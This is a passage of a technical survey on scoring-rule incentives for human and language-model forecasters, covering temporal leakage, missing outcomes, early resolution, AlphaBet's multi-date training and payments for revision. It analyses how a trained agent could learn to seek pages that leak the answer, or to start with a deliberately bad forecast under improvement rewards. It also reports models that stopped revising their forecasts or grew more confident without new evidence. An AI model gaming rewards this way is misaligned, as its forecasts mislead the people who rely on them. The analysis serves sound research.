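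The simplest protection against parametric leakage is to use only events that happened after the model's training data ends, as *Future-as-Label* does. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not enough, because language models cannot reliably judge whether a piece of their knowledge dates from before the cutoff (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026). *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) aims to estimate how much leakage has artificially improved a model's Brier score and to adjust the score accordingly. This helps with evaluation but does not undo training on leaked answers.

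Feature leakage is common when agents search the live web with a date filter. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) collected about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions, with Google's filter set to exclude anything published after the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. With DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

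Some of these pages had old publication dates but newer content. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article had a sidebar about a missile test in December 2023. Other pages revealed the answer by what they left out, such as a timeline of US-Iran conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war.

El Lahib and colleagues then had GPT-OSS-120B forecast 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with only clean pages, about the same as with no pages (0.244), and 0.108 with only the pages that contained major later information or the answer itself. The same model had classified the pages, so its labels and forecasts may share some errors, but the labels mostly agreed with those of human annotators.

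A strictly proper reward can be as high for a leaked answer as for a good forecast. If a page reveals the outcome, an agent gets the highest reward by reporting the matching probability, 0 or 1. An agent that controls its own searches can learn to look for such pages, a skill that is useless on open questions. Subtler leaks can also distort its forecasts. Suppose that when an article written beforehand points toward yes, the event happens 60% of the time, but half of the training articles that point toward yes were updated after the outcome and are always right. The event then happens for 80% of these training articles, so the model learns to report 80%. On live questions the right report is still 60%, and the error worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, nearly as much as the whole improvement on the 500 questions above.

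*Future-as-Label* excludes articles with missing or ambiguous dates but relies on publishers' dates for the rest, so an article that its publisher later updated could still get through. The untrained model scored 0.247 on the Metaculus questions, close to the 0.25 for always answering 50%, which suggests that the articles did not plainly reveal the answers. Weaker hints that a model learns to use only through training would not show up in that score. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) adds a language model that removes later or answer-revealing content from live search results, but any leak it misses still affects the reward. Live training largely avoids such leaks because the answer does not yet exist when the agent searches.

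### Missing outcomes

Outcomes are harder to get in live training. When FutureWorld checks in the evening, a website may not have published the result, an event may have been postponed, or the resolver may fail to match the published information to the question. FutureWorld drops these questions after one failed attempt. *Future-as-Label* also discards questions that its resolver cannot settle with high confidence.

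Dropping questions without a retrieved outcome does not change the best report if, given the same evidence, the outcome is equally likely to be retrieved whether or not the event happens. The model then learns from fewer questions, and perhaps a different mix of subjects, but the share of yes outcomes among similar questions stays the same. If the chances of retrieval differ, they act as outcome weights, and the earlier formula for the tilted target gives the best report.

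Suppose the resolver records 90% of events but only 60% of non-events. A forecaster who believes an event has a 30% chance does best to report 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.42), or about 39%. The table gives the best report for other beliefs and retrieval rates.

| Events recorded | Non-events recorded | Belief 5% | Belief 30% | Belief 50% | Belief 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 5% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
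| 90% | 60% | 7% | 39% | 60% | 93% |
| 60% | 90% | 3% | 22% | 40% | 86% |
| 90% | 30% | 14% | 56% | 75% | 96% |

These rates are an illustration and were not measured in FutureWorld, whose 36% figure covers events and non-events together. Many of its sources publish a result either way, such as a football score or the price of hogs, and whether a score is late has little to do with who won. The risk is greater for questions about whether something will be announced. An announcement leaves a record, but a resolver that finds no record may be unable to tell whether nothing was announced or the website is slow.

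Neither the overall share of missing outcomes nor calibration on the resolved questions shows whether the resolver misses events and non-events at different rates. In the 30% example, the resolver misses 31% of outcomes, but if it missed 31% of events and 31% of non-events, the best report would still be 30%. Of the questions that get an outcome, 39% resolve yes, so a model that reports 39% looks perfectly calibrated on any test set that drops the same questions.

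Looking up a sample of the missing outcomes by hand would reveal the bias. In the example, about 10% of them would be yes, compared with 39% of the retrieved outcomes. Without such a check, if 36% of outcomes are missing and 30% of the rest are yes, the true frequency of yes outcomes could be anywhere from 19% to 55%.

Developers have several ways to reduce the tilt:

- They can set a fixed deadline for every question and keep checking for some days afterwards. FutureWorld's own benchmark waits an extra day for this reason. If more checking found half of the missing outcomes of each kind, the rates would become 95% and 80%, and the best report would fall from 39% to about 34%.
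- They can write a default into the question, so that it resolves no unless a named source reports the event by a set date. The 10% of events that go unrecorded then count as non-events, and the best report is 0.9 × 30%, or 27%. This works badly if sources are often late. If only 64% of events were on record by the date, the best report would be 19%.
- They can reweight the reward, dividing it by 0.9 when the event happens and by 0.6 when it does not. This restores 30% as the best report but requires good estimates of both rates. If a developer thought the second rate was 75%, the best report would still be about 35%.

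Under GRPO, a program that reweights to correct for missing outcomes has to apply the weight after dividing by the group's standard deviation, or leave the division out. All the forecasts on a question share one outcome and therefore one weight, so if the program applies the weight first, the division cancels it and the bias from the missing outcomes remains.

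## Questions that can resolve early: Metaculus and Good Judgment Open

FutureWorld rewards every forecast a day later, but on many other questions the wait depends on the outcome. One Metaculus question was whether Emmanuel Macron would dissolve the French National Assembly before the end of his term. It could resolve yes on any day but no only when the term ended. A forecaster who gets her score at resolution therefore gets it sooner if the answer is yes. If she is impatient, or if the platform's formula gives extra credit on short questions, the score counts for more when the event happens, and she does best by reporting a probability higher than the one she believes.

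An early-yes question can resolve yes at any time before its deadline, but can resolve no only at the deadline. Whether a team will win a knockout tournament is an early-no question, because the team can be eliminated at any stage but can win only at the final. A fixed-date question, such as which party will control the US Senate after an election, resolves at a scheduled time whatever the answer.

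### An impatient forecaster

Hoga and Lehmann illustrate the problem with a best-of-three series between Alice and Bob. Alice has won the first game, so she can win the series in game 2 or game 3. A forecaster reports the probability that Alice wins the series and receives a strictly proper score as soon as the series ends. The forecaster values a point received after game 2 as much as 1 + d points received after game 3, where d is the forecaster's discount rate.

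If Alice loses the series, she loses it in game 3, so that outcome has a weight of 1. If she wins, the weight is 1 + d for a win in game 2 and 1 for a win in game 3, which averages 1 + d × P(early)/p. Putting these weights into the formula for the tilted target gives

r* = (p + P(early) d) / (1 + P(early) d).

Suppose the forecaster gives Alice a 20% chance of winning in game 2 and a 30% chance of winning in game 3, so that p is 50%, and d is 0.5. The forecaster's best report is 0.6/1.1, or 54.5%. It would be 50% if the forecaster did not discount or if Alice could not win early.

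On whether Bob will win, the same forecaster's best report is 45.5%, because the question can resolve early only if Bob loses. Some questions can resolve early in either direction. A candidate to succeed a company's chief executive may get the job early, but may also die or go to prison first. Whether the best report is above or below the forecaster's actual belief then depends on how likely each early ending is and how soon it would come.

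*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* quotes a forecaster who described this reasoning openly. He was in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell, a platform run from Georgetown University, and was commenting on whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook under antitrust law by January 2025. He wrote that a yes would earn him many points, while a no would come only years later, when he probably wouldn't care about his score.

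### Forecasting when an event will happen

Hoga and Lehmann also prove a version for forecasts of timing. Here the forecaster gives, for every date up to a deadline, the probability F(t) that the event will have happened by then. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) applies the Brier penalty to each of those probabilities and adds the penalties up over time. It is strictly proper. If the forecaster receives it when the event happens, at time T, and discounts it by e^(−dT), her best report becomes

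G(t) = F(t) × E[e^(−dT) | T ≤ t] / E[e^(−dT)].

To get this curve, she multiplies the probability of each date by what a payment on that date is worth to her, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. This shifts probability from late dates to early ones. The deadline, which stands for "not within the period", loses the most, so the reported chance that the event happens within the period also goes up.

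Suppose an event is certain to happen within a year and is equally likely on every day. The honest probability that it happens in the first six months is 50%. If a forecaster values a reward a year away at 37% of an immediate one (d = 1), its best report is 62%. As d grows without limit, the best report puts all the probability on the earliest possible date. Any shift is toward earlier dates, provided that later rewards are never worth more than earlier ones.

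### Forecasts on Metaculus

To find out whether people respond to this incentive, Hoga and Lehmann sorted 2,005 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus by hand. They classified 775 as fixed-date, 798 as early-yes and 197 as early-no, and set aside 235 that were ambiguous or could end early either way. Metaculus awards points based on the log score soon after a question resolves, and for most questions these points earn forecasters only reputation.

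Nobody can observe the forecasters' beliefs, so the test compares their calibration on fixed-date and early-yes questions. The main sample had 215,581 forecasts by 202 active forecasters. Events they gave a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time on fixed-date questions but 17.1% of the time on early-yes questions.

Differences in forecasters or topics could also have produced this gap. Different people might prefer different kinds of question, so Hoga and Lehmann fitted separate calibration lines for each forecaster and compared each person's results on the two kinds. Elections accounted for 25% of fixed-date forecasts and 3% of early-yes forecasts, so they also reweighted the data to balance 80 topic labels. The gap remained after both adjustments. The calibration slope was 0.129 lower for early-yes questions than for fixed-date questions, with a standard error of 0.012.

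The table shows what the fitted lines imply for events that happen with a given frequency.

| Actual frequency | Average forecast, fixed-date | Average forecast, early-yes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.1% | 15.1% |
| 30% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
| 50% | 51.6% | 57.7% |
| 70% | 70.4% | 79.1% |
| 90% | 89.1% | 100.4% |

The 100.4% is impossible and comes from fitting straight lines, which can go above 100%. Systematic error added about 0.011 to the average Brier score on early-yes questions, compared with 0.002 on fixed-date ones.

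### Is impatience the cause?

Hoga and Lehmann acknowledge that a mental bias on early-yes questions, such as a tendency to expect upheaval, would look the same in these data. Their main evidence against it is the early-no questions, where impatience should push forecasts down. Forecasts on those questions were lower, on average, than fixed-date forecasts for equally frequent events, but the pattern was less clear. Most of the 197 questions were also about competitions such as the Super Bowl and Formula 1, so a quirk of sports forecasting could also explain the lower forecasts.

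They also argue that a difference in difficulty should change the forecasts' sharpness but not their calibration. That is an assumption, since people can also be more overconfident about harder questions.

The size of the gap suggests that impatience is at most part of the explanation. Impatience would move a report from 70.4% to 79.1% only if a yes counted about 1.6 times as much as a no. The average forecast horizon was 227 days. Even if every yes were scored at once and every no 227 days later, forecasters would have to value points a year away at less than half as much as points today. The highest forecasts are even harder to explain this way. On early-yes questions, even these came true no more than about 90% of the time, and a forecaster who believed 90% would report 99% only if a yes counted 11 times as much as a no.

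Impatience should also distort a person's first forecast on a question more than her last, because the deadline is further away. The difference in slope was 0.124 for first forecasts and 0.115 for last ones, which is the predicted direction but well within the margin of error. The reported p-value is below 0.001, but the 202 forecasters answered many of the same questions, so their results depend on the same outcomes. A test that treats them as independent probably overstates the certainty.

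Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the incentive is larger than the measured effect, because people like to be honest and may not know how the scoring works. They call for a controlled experiment. Such an experiment could separate impatience from a habit of expecting change by asking some people "will it happen?" and others "will it not happen?" about the same event, and by varying when they are paid.

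### Four remedies

A platform could increase later rewards to offset the discounting, but it would have to know each forecaster's discount rate, and the rewards would become hard to follow. Removing rewards would remove a reason to be accurate, and forecasters would still gain reputation from an early success. Correcting the reports afterwards requires knowing how much forecasters distort them, and the Metaculus estimate is a poor guide to questions with other time horizons.

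Hoga and Lehmann prefer to replace early-yes questions with fixed-date ones. "When will China invade Taiwan?" becomes "Will China have invaded Taiwan by January 1?", and the platform pays on January 1 even if the invasion comes months earlier. Metaculus's cash prizes already arrive at a fixed time, so they should weaken the effect rather than cause it. Fixed dates also have drawbacks. Forecasters may not care about a payment on a distant date, and a forecast for a near date doesn't cover the long run. Asking about several dates gives only a coarse version of the full timing forecast. A platform also can't stop the public from praising a forecaster on the day her prediction comes true.

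### Participation weights on Good Judgment Open

Good Judgment Open is a public forecasting site from which the company Good Judgment recruits its "Superforecasters". The site's scoring rule, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* described it in 2021, rewards even a forecaster with unlimited patience for misreporting their beliefs.

Good Judgment Open runs on software from Cultivate Labs. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020) give its scoring formula in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*. For each day on which a forecaster has an active forecast, the software takes her Brier score and subtracts the median score of all forecasters that day. It averages these differences and multiplies the average by her participation rate, the share of the question's days on which she had an active forecast. The number of days she was active cancels out,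 so her score is the sum of the daily differences divided by the number of days the question was open.

The multiplication gives credit to people who start early, but the number of days a question stays open can depend on the outcome. Each of the first 10 days of a 100-day question counts for a tenth of the score if the question resolves yes after 10 days, but only a hundredth if it stays open until the deadline and resolves no.

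*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* gives an example in which an event has a 10% chance of happening two weeks from now. If it doesn't happen then, it never will, but the question stays open for the rest of the year. The forecaster reports r for the first two weeks and, if the event has not happened, zero afterwards. Her expected Brier penalty is

0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r².

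Her expected penalty is lowest at r = 74%, where it is 0.026, compared with 0.081 if she honestly reports 10%. The first two weeks count 26 times as much after a yes as after a no, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 26 to 9.

The distortion grows with the ratio of the question's scheduled length to the time until an early yes. If a two-year question has a 1% chance of resolving yes, and could do so only on the first day, the best report is 88%. (The paper gives 99.86%, which results from entering the probability as 1 instead of 0.01.) If an event has a 60% chance of happening at the midpoint of a question's life and no chance afterwards, the best early report is only 75%. The gain from exaggerating is smaller still if the chance is spread evenly over several days.

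The paper also cites a question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand by April 2021. The crowd's forecasts were too high at first, as the incentive would lead us to expect. A single question is weak evidence, and impatience or misjudgment could have produced the same pattern. The paper doesn't suggest that forecasters exaggerated deliberately, since people who happen to exaggerate may rise up the rankings and others may learn to do so by treating their scores as feedback.

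The flaw could also have affected research. The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, partly by pushing the crowd's average forecast toward 0% or 100%. An improper rule can make that practice look better than it is. In the 60% example, moving to 75% lowers the penalty from 0.168 to 0.150 under participation weights but raises it from 0.240 to 0.263 under the ordinary Brier score. According to the paper, the effect on the project's results was probably small. Good Judgment replied that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the tournament, but other participants voted against correcting it. It also said that the Superforecasters' in-house platform used a proper rule.

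The fix is to divide by the number of days the question was scheduled to be open. It is unclear whether Good Judgment Open has made this change. In reply to a forum post about incentive problems, BenRoesch, a developer at Cultivate Labs, defended relative Brier scores as a reward for early, accurate forecasts. He did not mention a correction for early closing. CSET-Foretell, which used the same software, later moved to the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in September 2024, still describes a relative Brier score and does not mention the correction. RAND has since shut the platform down, and its archive ranks forecasters by that score.

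### How Metaculus averages scores over time

Metaculus adopted time-averaged scores in October 2016. Its *New scoring system* (2016) explains that the change rewarded people for being right for as long as possible and addressed a concern about early resolutions. However, a last-minute forecast then had very little effect on the score.

Under the current rule in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, each forecast stands until the forecaster replaces it, and the platform averages her score over the whole period from the question's opening to its scheduled close. If the question resolves early, the average includes a score of zero for the remaining time.

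In the page's example, a question is open for five days and resolves yes. The forecaster makes no forecast on day 1, then reports 40% on day 2, 70% on days 3 and 4, and 80% on day 5. On a scale where 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, her daily scores are 0, −32, 49, 49 and 68, which average 27. If the question had been scheduled to run for ten days but still resolved after five, the remaining five days would each have scored 0, halving her average to 13.

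The zeros ensure that each day has the same weight whether or not the event happens. Forecasters often find them unfair, since someone who foresaw an early event gets a small score. In the two-week example above, the first two weeks would make up 2/52 of the score under either outcome, so the best report would be 10%. Some days can have more weight than others, as long as Metaculus fixes the weights in advance. For some purposes, Metaculus uses a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, usually when the crowd's forecast becomes visible.

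Time averaging does not make an impatient forecaster honest. She still receives her points sooner if the event happens, so she values the same total differently depending on the outcome, even though the weights inside the score are equal. Most of the forecasts that Hoga and Lehmann analysed date from after the 2016 change, so the flaw in Good Judgment Open's formula is unlikely to explain their result.

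### Discounting in reinforcement learning

Training can make a model favor earlier rewards, even though the model has no impatience of its own. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step before the reward arrives. If each step is a day and the reward arrives at resolution, the reward is discounted less when the question resolves yes early than when it resolves no late. Hoga and Lehmann's argument applies here because it covers any discounting that gives different outcomes different weights.

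Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance, a yes would resolve after 10 days, and a no would resolve after 90.

| Daily discount factor | Weight of a yes | Weight of a no | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 49% |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 96% |

A discount factor of 0.99 is ordinary when each step is one move in a game, but here it adds 19 percentage points to the forecast. Standard GRPO would largely cancel the discount, as it does other outcome weights, but would add a bias of its own.

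A developer who wants slow questions to count for less can give each question one fixed weight, set when the model makes its forecast. With γ = 0.99 and a 90-day deadline, every forecast on the question would have a weight of 0.40, even if the event happened on day 10. The best report then stays at 30%. The same applies to weights based on a question's topic or importance. (Scoring one question at several dates raises further issues, which arise in the training of *AlphaBet*.)

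Early resolution can bias a training set even without discounting. Suppose there are 200 year-long questions, each with a 30% chance of resolving yes, and a yes is equally likely to come at any time during the year. Half of them opened a year ago and have all resolved, 30 yes and 70 no. The other half opened six months ago, and so far about 15 have resolved yes and none have resolved no. A developer who trains on every resolved question has 45 yes outcomes out of 115, so the model learns to report 39%. Hoga and Lehmann removed 35 questions from their data to avoid this bias. A developer can also avoid it by admitting each question only after its scheduled deadline. In this example, the developer would leave out the 15 early yes outcomes until the other 85 questions have resolved.

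## Forecasts revised before the outcome is known: AlphaBet

A forecaster who follows a question for months usually revises her forecast several times before it resolves. A client can pay her for every forecast, for the last one, or for the changes, and the choice can affect what she reports. *AlphaBet* rewards every forecast. It trains one language model to forecast the same event on several dates, searching the news available on each date, and scores each forecast against the event's recorded outcome.

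### One event, several dates

The training set has 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each has between 3 and 10 forecast dates, for a total of 3,965 event-dates. The events, dates and tools come from a replay environment that Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Forecast-Dojo*.

On each forecast date, the model searches a news archive with its own queries, reads the articles it selects, and can run short Python programs, for example to extrapolate a trend or work out a base rate. It can repeat these steps, making up to 200 tool calls, before giving a probability for each listed outcome. The archive holds 18.8 million articles, and the search tool returns only those dated on or before the forecast date. The archive stores copies of the articles, which limits leaks from later edits, and the developers also removed event-dates whose evidence gave away the answer.

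The reward for each date's forecast is its Brier reward minus a penalty for malformed answers and calls to nonexistent tools. Training uses GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, with 16 attempts at each event-date.

The same outcome can be used to score the forecasts made on every date without pushing them all toward the same number. Suppose the early evidence gives each event in a group a 40% chance, and later news raises the chance to 70% for two-fifths of them and lowers it to 20% for the rest. If these probabilities are right, 40% of all the events will happen, including 70% of those whose chance rose and 20% of those whose chance fell. The model therefore learns to report 40% early on and either 70% or 20% later, depending on the news.

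Forecasting an event on extra dates adds forecasts but no new outcomes. The 3,965 scores are based on 1,028 outcomes, and a surprising outcome makes all the forecasts for that event look bad.

The choice of forecast dates can also make the best report differ from the forecaster's belief. An event with n eligible days gets roughly √n forecast dates. If the recorded close is the day the event ended, events that end early have more closely spaced dates. A 100-day question gets 10 dates if nothing happens, but 5 in the first month if the event happens on day 30. Forecasts from that month then count about 1.75 times as much if the event happens as if it doesn't, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 30% does best by reporting 43%. Spacing the dates by the scheduled deadline would avoid this.

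### Evidence missed and evidence misreported

*AlphaBet* compares a forecaster with an ideal one who knows the whole archive. It proves that the forecaster's expected loss in score is the sum of its information gap and its reporting gap. Under the Brier reward, both gaps are average squared distances.

Suppose the articles the model found support a probability of 50%. It missed another article, which would raise the probability to 70% in half of such cases and lower it to 30% in the other half. The model reports 60%. Missing the article adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the average penalty, and misreporting the evidence adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.05. The average of the squared distances from 60% to 70% and from 60% to 30% is also 0.05.

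The proof assumes that nothing the model reads or carries over in its notes reveals more about the outcome than the dated archive does. The proof also covers only the sum of the gaps, so a model could become worse at searching and still earn more reward if its reporting improved enough.

### What training on several dates changed

The table shows results on 230 later events, with 797 event-dates from March to May 2026. The Brier score again ranges from 0 to 2. Every row except the last uses GLM-4.5-Air.

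| Model | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 0.731 |
| OpenForecaster's training method | 42.8% | 0.765 |
| Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster | 45.8% | 0.671 |
| *AlphaBet*, one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 |
| *AlphaBet*, several dates, with notebook | 49.3% | 0.630 |
| *AlphaBet*, several dates, no notebook | 50.5% | 0.626 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 50.0% | 0.624 |

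OpenForecaster's poor Brier score partly reflects the test, which spread the probability left over from its single answer evenly across the other options.

The single-date model trained on the same 1,028 events, but with one fixed date for each. These dates came equally from the early, middle and late stages of the events. Using several dates per event improved the Brier score by a further 0.042. The improvement was 0.072 for forecasts made more than 14 days before the event closed, 0.051 at 7 to 14 days, 0.035 at 3 to 7 days, and 0.017 within three days.

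The benefit may come from more varied training data rather than from learning to revise. Both runs had the same training budget per step, so the single-date model trained on each of its event-dates nearly four times as often, which encourages memorising. The version without a notebook also never receives its earlier forecasts. It learns to make a good forecast on any date, and its revisions are the differences between separate forecasts.

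To measure the two gaps, the developers saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found. They then asked several models without search tools to forecast using these articles.

| Model reading the articles | No articles | Untrained model's articles | Trained model's articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained GLM-4.5-Air | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
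| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. The articles the trained model found improved the score of every model that read them by 0.011 to 0.016. Better reporting contributed roughly four times as much as better searching. More than half of the reporting gain appeared even without articles, which suggests that much of it came from better default probabilities.

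The two effects add up to 0.074, less than the full improvement of 0.105. The untrained model scored 0.731 when it did its own research but 0.702 when it only had to read the articles it had found. Part of this difference may come from how the tests scored unusable answers, since the main test gave them the worst possible score and the reading test counted them as equal probabilities.

### Notes that earn no credit

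In the notebook version, the model ends each date by writing down its current probabilities, the supporting evidence and any open questions. It starts the next date in a new conversation that contains only the question and these notes. This version scored 0.630, slightly worse than the 0.626 without notes, and each training step took 2.3 times as long. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the result is stronger evidence that the notes did not help than that they hurt.

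A plausible explanation, given in *AlphaBet*, is that the notes earn no credit for later forecasts. Training reinforces everything the model writes on a given date according to that date's score alone. Suppose one attempt reports 40% and leaves careful notes, while another reports 35% and leaves careless ones. If the event doesn't happen, 35% scores better, so training favours the careless notes even if they make the next forecast worse. Rewarding the notes for later forecasts too could correct this, but *AlphaBet* leaves that to future work.

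### Why the expected revision is zero

An honest forecaster cannot expect her forecast to rise. If she thought tomorrow's forecast would be 50% on average, she would have reason to report 50% today. In the earlier example, her forecast moves from 40% to 70% with probability 0.4 and to 20% with probability 0.6, so its average tomorrow is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. By the law of total expectation, tomorrow's probability, averaged over all the news that might arrive, equals today's probability.

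A forecast on a single question can still drift for months. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within 100 days and is equally likely on each day. After a quiet first day, which has a probability of 99.7%, the forecast should fall by about 0.2 percentage points. If the event happens that day, the forecast should jump by 70 points. The frequent small falls and the rare large rise cancel on average.

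This tests how well a forecaster revises. Over many questions, her revisions should average zero, whatever she knew when she made the earlier forecast. If upward revisions tend to follow upward revisions, she is reacting too slowly. Her expected Brier reward should also improve by exactly her average squared revision, which is 0.06 in the example. If her forecasts move a lot but her scores barely improve, she is mostly reacting to noise.

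### Four ways to pay for revisions

Suppose the forecaster believes the event is 40% likely at first and 70% likely after good news. The table shows her best reports if she cares about her total Brier reward.

| Payment | Best first report | Best second report |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the dated scores | 40% | 70% |
| Score of the last forecast only | Any | 70% |
| Improvement over her previous report, first report unscored | 100% | 70% |
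| Sum of the dated scores, less a penalty for changing | 40% | 60% |

Summing the scores of the forecasts made at each date gives the forecaster a reason to report every one honestly, as does any sum of strictly proper scores with fixed weights. Scoring only the last forecast gives her a reason to report that one honestly, but no reason to take care over the earlier ones.

If a forecaster's pay is the score of her second report minus the score of her first, she gains by making the first as inaccurate as she can. Suppose she believes the probability is 40%. Reporting 40% first has an expected squared error of 0.24, while reporting 100% has one of 0.60, so the false report raises her expected pay by 0.36. If the client also pays for the first report's improvement over a fixed starting forecast, the first report's score cancels out, and she is paid only for how much her last report improves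 on the starting forecast.

A model would learn to exploit this loophole only if training credited early reports with later rewards. *AlphaBet* credits each date separately, so the previous report's score is a constant that the current report cannot change. Passing later rewards back to earlier notes is safe when the total reward is the sum of the scores from each date, but if the scheme rewards improvement, it would also teach the model to start with a bad forecast.

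The penalty case starts from an earlier report of 0.4 and a new belief of 0.7. Let the penalty be half as steep as the score, so that she loses half the squared change from her previous report. She then minimises

(r − 0.7)² + ½(r − 0.4)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives r = (0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4)/1.5 = 0.6. Reporting 0.6 instead of 0.7 lowers her expected score by 0.01 but reduces the penalty from 0.045 to 0.020. If her belief stays at 70% and she maximises each date's reward separately, her next two reports are 66.7% and 68.9%. The revision test detects such repeated small steps in the same direction. With only two dates, her first report stays honest, because she expects no change in her belief on average and so gains nothing by adjusting the report in advance.

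A penalty proportional to the size of the change would prevent small revisions. At 0.2 per unit of change, she would again report 60%, but she would not revise at all if her belief moved by 10 points or less.

Concern for reputation can discourage forecasters from revising even when no scoring formula penalises revision. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (Lukyanov, 2026) models experts who report twice and care only about appearing able. More able experts follow new evidence that contradicts their first report, but less able ones sometimes repeat their first report, because standing by a forecast that proves right looks good. Learning that a colleague agreed makes them more likely to ignore the new evidence. Under some conditions, a platform does best to reveal some agreements and hide every disagreement until the experts have revised. Experts who hear nothing then have some reason to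 suspect disagreement, which makes it easier for them to change their minds. The gain is small, at about three more correct decisions per thousand than with full disclosure in one numerical example.

### Profiting from a later correction

Prediction markets often pay for improvement over the market's current forecast rather than over the forecaster's own earlier one. An expert who reports twice may be tempted to mislead the market first and earn money by correcting it later. *The Strategy of Experts for Repeated Predictions* (Ban, Azar and Mansour, 2017) gives an example in which the expert does best by making a dishonest first report under any scoring rule.

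Suppose the outcome will be 100. The expert receives two signals, one before and one after the market receives its own. The market's signal is 108, and each of the expert's is equally likely to be 108 or 92. Anyone who sees both 108 and 92 can average them and get 100. If the expert reveals her first signal, the market has a 50% chance of working out the answer before her second report, leaving her nothing to add. If she hides it, she has a 75% chance of being able to announce the answer herself.

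Ban and colleagues also prove that honesty is best in a more regular setting. The market's forecast of a number follows a random walk with normally distributed steps, the expert knows part of each step in advance, and the log score determines her pay. Suppose 10 periods remain and she knows half of the market's uncertainty. If she reports a number 2 too high, she loses 0.40 in expected score. By the time 5 periods remain, the market's own news has reduced the distortion to 1.33, and correcting it gains her only 0.27. The proof uses the fact that an honest report has an expected revision of zero, so the lie's only effects are the immediate loss and the smaller gain from correcting the remaining distortion.

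The result requires reporting dates that do not depend on what the expert says. If she were invited back only when her last forecast differed enough from the market's, she might exaggerate to get another chance. The proof does not cover yes-or-no events or several competing experts. According to earlier work that Ban and colleagues describe, the best strategy with two people depends on how their information combines. Someone who reports both before and after a colleague should be honest immediately if each person's information is worth less once the other's is known, but should wait if the two pieces are worth more together. In mixed cases, she may do best to mislead.

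### How language models revise their forecasts

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from late December 2025 to March 2026 one day at a time. Each day, agents could revise their forecasts on 330 open-ended questions, naming up to five possible answers to each. A forecast scores 1 minus the sum of its squared errors, so naming no answer scores 0. For a single answer, this equals the RLCR reward. The time-weighted version averages each question's daily scores, much as Metaculus does. If a forecast scores 0.2 for 60 days and its replacement scores 0.7 for 20, the average is 0.325. Making the same change 20 days earlier would raise it to 0.45. Agents can see each question's closing date from the start, so the weights are fixed and honest reporting remains the best strategy.

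In early runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus hardly revised their forecasts. They submitted them on the first day and then just advanced the calendar, until the researchers added prompts to encourage updates. When several models started from Qwen3.6 Plus's poor forecasts, none improved them enough to reach a score of 0. The poor start held back GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored above 0 with their own starting forecasts.

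GPT 5.5, the best model in the test, answered 24.8% of questions correctly when it revised its forecasts day by day, and 31.2% when it forecast each question from scratch one day before resolution. The forecasts made from scratch did not have significantly better Brier scores, however, because the model distributed its probabilities poorly.

Goel and colleagues also cut off the news after the first day. GPT 5.5 kept raising its confidence in later updates without new evidence, and its score eventually fell below 0. An honest forecaster can become more confident if she finds something she had missed in old articles, but her score should then improve. The agents sometimes treated their old notes as established facts, which led to confident mistakes.

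Even so, all three models that Goel and colleagues tested without memory did worse without it. Notes may matter more in FutureSim because agents follow hundreds of questions at once and can record lessons from those that have resolved. In Ye and colleagues' tests, which replay each event separately, a notebook improved the Brier score for only 6 of 12 models. It more clearly reduced cost, by a median of 24% for the five proprietary models.

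Those 12 models did improve as evidence arrived. With research tools but no notebook, their average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without tools it stayed near 0.769. Between consecutive dates, the score improved by 0.071 when the most new evidence had appeared and by only 0.007 when the least had. Models that recorded more new evidence in their notebooks also tended to improve more (rank correlation 0.74), while the number of searches was less correlated with improvement (0.31).

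Market prices improved much faster, from 0.597 to 0.438. Over all dates the market scored 0.498, compared with 0.546 for the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol with a notebook. Traders may have used information that was not in the news archive. But Ye and colleagues removed events on which the market was already nearly certain of the correct outcome. If they kept events on which the market was nearly certain and wrong, the comparison understates the market's lead. A model trained on events filtered this way would also learn that near-certain events fail to happen more often than they do.

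## Forecasts scored against other forecasts: self-resolving markets

Some questions resolve too late to pay anyone for a forecast, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Others never resolve, such as how many deaths a mask mandate would have prevented in a country that never had one. A client can instead score a forecast against another person's forecast, but a strictly proper rule then rewards the forecaster for predicting what the other person will report, which may differ from what she believes.

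### How the market pays without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that works in four steps:

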